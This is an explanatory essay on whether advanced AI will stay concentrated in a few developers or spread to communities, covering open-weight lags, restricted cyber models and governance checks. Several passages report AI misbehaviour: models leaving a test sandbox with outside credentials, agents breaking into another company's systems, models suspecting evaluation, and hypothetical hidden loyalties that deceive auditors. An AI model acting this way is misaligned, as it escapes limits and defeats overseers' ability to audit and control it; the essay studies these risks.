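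These examples show that large groups can run things together without a conventional owner, but they are poor evidence that a community can do without money. Linux and Wikipedia produce information, which costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a second tonne of wheat takes about as much land as the first. Mondragon makes physical goods, but it sells them on ordinary markets. Somebody also has to decide who goes without when people ask for more than the ecological limit allows.

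### Personal computers as a precedent

In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as tools of the military. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, recalls in *All Watched Over* (2026) that some Californian hobbyists expected computers to liberate people once they became small and cheap. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. People who expect robots to become as common as cars hope for something similar.

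Barak shares the hobbyists' aim but doesn't claim that AI is heading the same way. Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems and the data centres that house them keep growing. He worries that power could become concentrated by default. But he argues that the technology doesn't determine the outcome, because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual autonomy. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he counts the AI itself as a party, however well its makers have trained it.

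Barak also rejects the idea of concentrating power in good hands now and spreading it later. Bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes, and he thinks this plan could fail in the same way. He works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. But he points out that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that concentration is inevitable, but much less reason to expect cheap local machines. It also relies on legislators who can still overrule the companies and officials who benefit from central control. If the pessimists are right about lost leverage, overruling them will get harder every year, so legislators would have to make Barak's choice early.

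In the Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a crypto investor draws a much stronger conclusion from the same history, predicting that networks of independent contributors could beat both companies and states. Earlier in 2026, one such network trained a 72-billion-parameter model on independently owned computers. In June, the developers of Pluralis, another network, tested a new training method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using thousands of processors, including some in ordinary gaming machines. People can evidently train sizeable models outside corporate data centres, but a large number of parameters doesn't make a model good, and neither run shows that such networks can keep up with the most advanced models.

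### Systems that already work

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, covers what people have already built. Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives, included three case studies that builders wrote about their own projects, and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working systems exist everywhere else. They also concluded that the alternatives don't depend on matching frontier AI.

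Interviewing builders is a good way to find out which systems exist, but it is less reliable for judging how well they work, because builders tend to believe in their projects and people whose projects failed are harder to find. A system can also work well and have very few users, so the map doesn't show that power over AI is becoming less concentrated.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes several examples of local control over AI. In the far north of New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. This means no company can cut them off mid-season by closing their account.

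Switzerland has gone further and trained a general language model, Apertus. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code, so others can study how it was made and build on it. Imanol Schlag (2026), one of its builders, gives several reasons for having a national model, including that users can run it on their own premises, keep their data there and avoid being tied to one supplier. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, concludes that Apertus has made Switzerland less dependent on foreign models and built up local expertise, but has not given the country full AI sovereignty.

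Spain likewise trained its ALIA model at a public supercomputing centre, in Barcelona. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models with open data and code but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power, as Schneier notes in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. It may therefore need those companies' help to train the next version.

Apertus and ALIA belong to countries with supercomputers. A town would more likely use a model that somebody else trained, and many of the best open-weight models come from companies that could stop releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto for widely shared AI in August 2026. Mike Masnick agreed with him in Techdirt about the dangers of centralisation but called him the last person anyone should trust to deliver the alternative. If Meta or a Chinese developer stopped publishing models, towns could keep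 using the ones they had already downloaded, but these would slowly fall behind.

Brookings (2026), the American think tank, concludes that sovereignty over the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models, is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". A community can't be completely self-sufficient either, but it can gain a lot by limiting how quickly a supplier could hurt it. A company that provides AI over the internet can cut off a town in minutes. If the town runs AI on its own computers, a chipmaker that refuses to sell to it only stops it from replacing them as they wear out, and the town may have years to find another source.

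All the systems described here process information. They could advise a farmer or help a council translate its notices, but they can't do physical work such as digging a field. They support the claim that communities can run useful models locally, but provide almost no evidence on the claim about robots.

### When good enough AI is enough

Advocates of local AI can argue that a community only needs models that can do particular jobs, even if frontier models are more capable. A model that can recognise cassava disease is just as useful to a farmer when a company in California has a better one. Much of local government is similar, since a council can keep its accounts and plan road repairs with a fairly modest model.

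Simple tools sometimes work better than large AI models. At a meeting reported by the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, researchers discussed identifying which language a web page is in. Across very large numbers of pages, large GPT-class models did worse than a simple statistical model based on short sequences of text, and cost far more to run.

The opposing view is that dependence comes from relative power, so a community can meet all its own standards and still be subject to someone more powerful. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* replies to campaigners who want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. It argues that community-run systems will never match the leading laboratories' models, and that even a large number of them would not end the concentration of power in model development. The institute would rather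 have many independent institutions use the laboratories' models, so that the laboratories have to satisfy all of them. This would give communities bargaining power as customers, but only while the laboratories needed customers.

Relative ability matters in contests. A town whose AI drafts excellent contracts may still lose to a company whose AI finds a loophole in them. The same is true of hacking, political persuasion and war. If the town's systems become twice as good while an opponent's become ten times as good, the town may be worse off, even though its harvest has improved.

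Communities can also face competition for what they need to grow food, because an expanding automated industry might need the same land, water and energy. If the town rents its fields, it may lose them to a higher bidder even though its robots work as well as ever. Self-government also takes more than doing routine jobs well, since a council that keeps perfect accounts can still lose an election because of an outside company's persuasion campaign.

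"Good enough" is therefore a reasonable standard for subsistence and everyday administration as long as a community securely controls its land, energy and political institutions. Its ability to keep that control against a determined opponent depends much more on how powerful it is relative to that opponent.

### Helping the weaker side hold out

A weaker party can survive a contest if defending is much easier than attacking. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants developers to build technology that gives defenders this advantage. He set out his approach in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology is enormously valuable and that delaying it does a lot of harm, but he thought AI was different enough to need special care. In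 a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he objected that both enthusiasts and pessimists had too many plans that gave a few people "extreme and opaque power".

Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. At a 2024 Ethereum conference where he presented *The d/acc Vision*, the organisers listed fields including computer security, defence against biological threats, better ways for the public to work out what is true, decentralised AI and physical resilience.

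Good defences could make up for a small community's weaker AI. Software with very few flaws is hard to break into even for a much better hacker, and a town with its own power supply is harder to blackmail by threatening to cut off the grid. But it is hard to keep people building such defences. Investors put money where they expect profit, which may be in technologies for attack or central control, and d/acc relies on developers and their admirers caring for generations about the difference between those technologies and defensive ones. Many tools can also be used for both attack and defence, since an AI that finds flaws for a town to fix can find the same flaws in its neighbour's systems.

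Defence is also easier when there are many different targets. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of breaking into each of 20 towns' robot systems. If the towns use unrelated software and each attempt is independent, the chance of breaking into all 20 is about one in a million. If every town uses the same software with the same possible flaw, the chance is one in two. The attacker gets into ten towns on average either way, so variety makes it far less likely that every town is breached but doesn't make any one town safer.

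Mass production works against this variety. The easiest way to make robots as affordable as cars is to build millions of nearly identical ones, and towns that buy the same model may all receive the same faulty or malicious update. An attacker can also take towns one at a time, so the others must help while they still can. That requires an alliance with shared commitments, and each member gives up some freedom by joining.

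Buterin himself doesn't think decentralisation is enough for the most powerful AI. His follow-up essay of January 2025, which Haig described in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, contained two proposals for AI safety, according to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive. One would make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. The other would create a mechanism for a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial-scale AI hardware. Some person or group would need the authority to trigger that pause for everyone, including communities that would rather carry on.

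## The case for keeping the strongest systems in few hands, under checks

A switch that could pause AI everywhere makes sense only if some capabilities are too dangerous for everybody to have. Many people who work on AI safety think so. They agree that a handful of very powerful AI developers is a danger, but they think it would be worse if thousands of people could start an epidemic or shut down a country's hospitals. They would leave those capabilities with a few holders, subject to outside checks.

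This argument concerns AI with capabilities such as breaking into well-defended computers or designing pathogens. Most AI would remain unrestricted. A village could run a crop-disease model or a harvesting robot without anybody's permission, because neither can kill a million people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom thinks this is luck, because nobody was checking the colour first.

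His main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose a bomb needed only a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A government could ban research into the physics, but students and scientists abroad would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. The few people who want to blow up a city would then be able to do it.

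Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and states can't reliably cooperate on global problems when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade.

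He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In his view, a general defence against black balls would require real-time surveillance of everybody on Earth and much stronger global governance. He suggests milder measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Restricted AI access works similarly, in that the customer gets a service while the provider keeps the model and can watch for misuse.

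Bostrom's historical examples are awkward for his argument, though. He mentions European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force, which had catastrophic effects on indigenous peoples in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those peoples suffered because outsiders had technology they lacked. A small community today has reason to fear that kind of disaster as well as a bomb that is easy to make.

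### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose N holders have a dangerous capability and each has a chance p of misusing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing its system in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders. It passes 50% at roughly 700 holders and reaches about 99.995% with 10,000. To bring the chance down to 1% with 10,000 holders, each holder's yearly chance of misuse would have to fall about a thousandfold, to one in a million.

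At the same rate, even with only ten holders, the chance that at least one misuses the capability over fifty years is 39%. This is why people who favour few holders also want checks on them.

The formula assumes that one holder's misuse doesn't change the chance of another's. But real holders may share an ideology, copy each other's crimes or run software with the same flaw. If a shared flaw were the only danger, a thief who found it could misuse all 10,000 systems at once, and the yearly chance of misuse would be 0.1% however many holders there were. The formula also uses the same p for everyone, although a company with a security department differs from a teenager with a grudge, and nobody has measured p for either.

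The formula counts a stolen database and an engineered plague as one misuse each. At p = 0.1%, 10,000 holders would commit about ten misuses a year, and ten holders about one a century. Concentration then causes more expected harm only if the average misuse by one of the ten does more than a thousand times as much damage as the average misuse by one of the 10,000. That is conceivable for hacking, because someone with sole use of the best AI might take over a country, whereas 10,000 people with equal tools might mostly steal data and fix one another's security flaws. It is very hard to believe for a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The case for few holders is therefore much stronger in biology than in computer security.

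### Restricted access in 2026

AI developers began restricting access for computer security reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. According to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), only organisations such as the US government had access at first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also let companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The companies had to work quickly because other developers, and eventually open models, were likely to catch up.

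In June Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the public with safeguards, and it has since sold each new model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the latest two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos.

OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as reaching its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that the model went first to a limited group in Daybreak, a security programme that organisations apply to join, and that paying customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so OpenAI has released the model widely while limiting its advanced hacking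 ability to a few users.

Since October the developers have given more people access, but in tiers. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, while offering Astra to more defenders for testing (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, also released in November, passes blocked security requests to an older model. Anthropic says it blocks about 60% fewer such requests than the previous version did (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). At the end of November, Anthropic announced access to Mythos 5.2 for American public bodies that pass its checks (Anthropic, 2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*).

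OpenAI's own results show why it is cautious. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks that exploit 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Of these, 588 were new, even though experts have inspected that code for years. The work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,300 per flaw, which a small criminal gang could afford. The attacks require some existing access to the target machine, and the software's maintainers have since fixed the flaws.

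Defenders want these tools for the same reason. The Vanguard USA also reports security researchers' complaint that Daybreak's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Access rules slow down people who apply for permission, which criminals don't do. The complaint becomes stronger as open-weight models get closer to the frontier.

Rivals can also copy an ability without stealing the model, by training their own system on the model's answers. Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale and that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it has an interest in both claims being believed.

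This arrangement both helps and limits small communities. A hospital in a small country can benefit from Mythos without having access to it, because others use it to fix flaws in the browser and operating system that the hospital runs. But if the hospital wants to search its own software for flaws with the best tools, it has to meet criteria that an American company wrote and can change.

### Checks on the holders

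Among other checks, people who worry about AI-enabled coups have proposed that developers publish rules on what anyone may order their AI to do. The rules might require the AI to refuse to help suspend an election or spy on judges, even when the company's chief executive gives the order. Outsiders could then compare the AI's behaviour with the rules.

Someone has to be able to amend the rules, however, and whoever can do so can also remove the protection. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, points out that the most obvious arrangement gives a project's governing board final authority over changes and unclear cases. Published rules would protect people much better if changing them required public notice and the consent of someone outside the company.

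An AI with a hidden loyalty might follow the published rules until whoever it secretly served needed it to break them. Auditors looking for such a loyalty would need the training data and records as well as the finished model, because an AI built to deceive will behave well in ordinary tests. They could measure their skill by having a colleague plant a loyalty for them to find. They would have to repeat the audit for every new version.

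Recent models are harder to audit. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An audit that only observes a model's behaviour has the same difficulty predicting what the model will do in real use.

Another proposal is to share access among several parties, either by giving each its own copy or by requiring all of them to approve each use. These arrangements have opposite effects on the risk of misuse. If three parties each have a copy and a 0.1% yearly chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse is about 0.3% a year. If all three must approve each use and they decide independently, the chance that they all consent to a misuse is one in a billion. That estimate is far too low if one party can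 frighten the other two into agreeing. Joint approval also lets any one party block a good use, such as repairing a power grid during an attack. Separate copies, despite the higher risk of misuse, make it less likely that one party gains exclusive control.

Forethought's note considers a world in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. It suggests that a coalition of democracies should run the project, so that if one member turns authoritarian, the others can resist. Countries' votes would be weighted, because one vote per country would give each person in about a hundred small states at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. The weights would be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would renegotiate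 it.

Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Their people could live well and still be marginalised. The note accepts their exclusion partly because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. But people in the excluded countries would get a vote only if that last step were taken. It is also unclear what would make the reassurances credible once the coalition could overpower everyone.

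A much older legal answer to concentrated power is to divide it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, with each able to check the others. The term "actor" describes what such systems do and does not imply that AI is a person. The proposal covers only liberal democracies with market economies.

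Counting AI as a separate actor could hide who commands it. If an army's robots obey the president, they add to the president's power, and a constitution that lists the robots as an independent check would misstate who can stop the president. A more ordinary division of power would have a legislature write the rules, an agency run the system, independent auditors inspect it and a court hear complaints. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that regulation tends to arrive when companies deploy AI, after they have made the design choices that are hardest to undo. The division of power would therefore have to start before training.

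The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed in September 2026 with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), is much weaker than any of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
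3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The layers are sensible, but nobody can enforce them. The government appoints no auditor, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves without a common testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company could therefore withdraw without breaking the law. The controls also concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI that misbehaves. They offer little protection against a chief executive or president who gives a well-behaved AI an unlawful order.

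### Decentralisation inside a framework

Alex Chalmers, who wrote the Cosmos Institute essay on why decentralisation fails, takes a position between central control and community ownership. According to Belshaw's summary in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers holds that local control succeeds only within a wider framework that assigns responsibilities, helps local groups work together and intervenes if they fail.

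Chalmers takes the framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how fishing villages and farmers manage shared resources without a state or a private owner. Many of their arrangements failed. In those that lasted, the users made the rules, lived with the results, and had several overlapping ways of catching cheats. In eastern Spain, for instance, local associations divide the water within each irrigation canal. A tribunal above them settles disputes between the communities but leaves the farmers to run the canals. It has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

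Chalmers would have oncologists govern AI in cancer medicine, because using it teaches them how it fails. Without waiting for a new law, a licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could decline to buy the tools. He would reserve a few problems for states, acting alone or together. These include securing the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

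Chalmers also raises hard questions about handing AI to "communities". Somebody has to decide who belongs to a community, and an organised minority that attends every meeting can end up running it. These questions are less troubling for towns, which have borders and elections, than for scattered groups of people affected by an AI system. But a town can also oppress its own members. He cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, on how pressure to conform can leave even a decentralised community unfree.

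One reader commenting on the essay objected that taxi drivers, if asked as experts, might declare self-driving cars unsafe to save their jobs. A more serious problem is that Ostrom's farmers shared a canal and had roughly similar power, so an upper tier could be small and mild, whereas the upper tier for frontier AI would have to control companies and governments far stronger than any irrigation association. Chalmers has a good answer to who should govern AI in a clinic, but he says very little about who would restrain the upper tier when it intervenes.

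### Who decides who may work at the frontier

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. He objects that a few private companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to quietly worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but it bothers Konwinski that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

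Anthropic has since made a similar decision more openly. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic held back the 5.2 models' progress in some research skills that could speed up AI development. This openness deals with the complaint about secrecy but not the complaint about authority.

Konwinski also argues that restriction makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The large developers do make mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI took days to find out. So p has to include accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and a small N doesn't guarantee a small p.

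Developers can reduce such accidents. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, where the models could solve most tasks only by getting out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. These are the company's own figures, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

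People can only learn from mistakes they survive. Engineers can learn from a plane crash that kills two hundred passengers, but no one would be able to learn much from one of Bostrom's black balls. Konwinski's argument therefore works well for software flaws, which people can patch, but badly for pathogens.

His remedy is a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, paid for with public, philanthropic and company money. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories. By the misuse arithmetic, it would add fairly little risk, since an eleventh holder as careful as the other ten raises the yearly chance from 1.0% to 1.1%. If every visiting researcher could leave with a copy of the model, the number of holders would rise into the thousands, so the commons would need strict access rules and a committee to apply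 them. Scientists would then need that committee's permission instead of Anthropic's, which would be an improvement if the public could replace the committee.

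## Will capable AI stay with a few developers?

A committee can decide who may use a frontier model only while few organisations can build one. If rivals can soon build and publish something as good, restricting access will do little more than delay wider use. Otherwise, towns and small countries will have to deal with whichever developers remain.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic example, because a second line between the same towns costs about as much as the first but has to share its passengers. AI seems similar, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer one more question costs very little. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly for similar reasons.

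Let F be the cost of training a model, c the cost of one answer and Q the number of answers customers want. One company can then supply the whole market for

F + cQ

Two companies would spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model. One company is always cheaper in this simple version, but the saving may be too small to keep a rival out. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running the model. At those figures, one company would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion, about 17% more. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, so a market that size could cover the duplication. If training cost $20 billion and running costs stayed the same, two companies would spend 80% more than one. The case against natural monopoly therefore depends on demand for AI growing roughly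 as fast as the cost of training it.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, put even more weight on what they call fast following. A company that waits six months can match today's best model for much less money. One reason is that researchers keep finding more efficient methods, which halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. They point out that a railway would have been hard to monopolise if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that settles for a slightly weaker model can save most of the cost.

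Matching a leading model would still be expensive if followers relied on efficiency gains alone. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $595 million six months later. In practice, followers have done better. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of overall capability (148 and 150). Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing to train, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

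Some of the followers' savings may come from training on answers from the leaders' models. Anthropic says it has now made this much harder. If Anthropic is right and other leaders do the same, following them will become slower or more expensive.

Some antitrust scholars expect AI to become concentrated in the way social networks did. More users would supply more data, the data would improve the model, and the better model would attract more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so a developer needs good practice problems more than a huge number of users. Their argument is convincing for mathematics, where anyone with the skill can write problems, but less so for office work, because a developer whose AI already does jobs for thousands of firms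 can see which ones it gets wrong and build practice problems around them.

Early leads haven't lasted so far. In 2017 Google invented the design behind modern language models and had more money and computers than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

Competition between developers doesn't necessarily spread power to anybody else. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins, but are still immensely powerful. Even if five developers competed fiercely on price, one government could still tell all five which countries they may serve.

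### A lead that customers keep paying for

In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion, April 2026), the economist Noah Smith explained how two companies might still dominate. A few months earlier, he had wondered whether AI would become a low-margin business like airlines. Since then, AI that writes software on its own had begun to earn a lot of money, mostly for Anthropic, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

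Smith expects computer security to strengthen the leading developers further. A bank has to defend itself against the best AI that a thief might use, so last year's model isn't good enough, however cheap it is. The thief likewise needs the best AI to get past the bank's defences. Smith thinks similar arms races could develop in lawsuits, financial trading, fraud prevention and advertising. He acknowledges that Google and the Chinese developers could still catch up if progress slows.

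His argument about software looks weaker than it did in April. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that by August the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

The security argument has held up better. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker evidently doesn't need the best AI for this, but defenders now have to deliver fixes faster, and many will pay for the best AI to help.

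No provider dominates usage on OpenRouter, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, but revenue is probably more concentrated because open-weight models are so cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If each did half the work at those prices, DeepSeek's model would earn about 2% of the revenue, so a developer can have many users and still struggle to pay for its next model.

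### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It combined results from many tests into a single score for each model. Then, for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted the time since that date as the lag.

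The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grows to six months.

In an earlier study, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. So they have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but, by this measure, haven't been closing the gap.

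The real lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

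AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave each model up to five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

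AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines without human help. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

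AISI warns that these results don't show how far open-weight models trail in anything except hacking. They also don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later estimates of the lag vary with the subject. In September, Epoch tested whether AI could work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, it estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. By his count on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

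Open-weight models may no longer lag on some narrow tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark for financial research. A cooperative that wants help with its accounts might therefore lose nothing by using an open-weight model. For general use, published estimates put the lag at roughly three to seven months, and the private tests suggest that the true figure is near the top of that range or above it.

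### Who keeps publishing

These lags exist only because some companies give away models that cost them millions of dollars to train. Goldstein and Salib say that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team keep the market competitive by doing this. But Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' own services. Alibaba has published many other Qwen models, so it decides case by case which ones to give away.

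Chinese developers led in open-weight AI for most of 2026, but in October Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In November the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model. Nvidia has an obvious reason to keep releasing open models, since people who run their own models have to buy chips. A start-up that hopes to sell access to its model has more reason to stop publishing the weights once the model is good enough to sell.

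If every leading publisher stopped publishing today, the lag would grow by a month every month, so a community that now trails by four months would trail by 28 months in two years.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose that some measure of ability, such as the length of the jobs an AI can finish, doubles every D months, and that followers trail by L months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

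2^(L/D)

The gap in ability between a leading AI developer and a follower can widen even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. For example, a follower four months behind might have AI that can handle two-hour jobs. The leader's AI could then handle four-hour jobs if the length of job AI can do doubles every four months, but 32-hour jobs if it doubles every month.

The table shows how many times as much the leader can do as a follower can. It includes a twelve-month lag because Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the frontier within a year.

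| Lag | Ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The leader's advantage can grow even as the lag shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. If the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4 over the same period, the leader's advantage would have grown from 2 times to about 2.6 times. These doubling times are invented, but AISI saw some of its largest jumps so far in April 2026, so the advantage could be growing.

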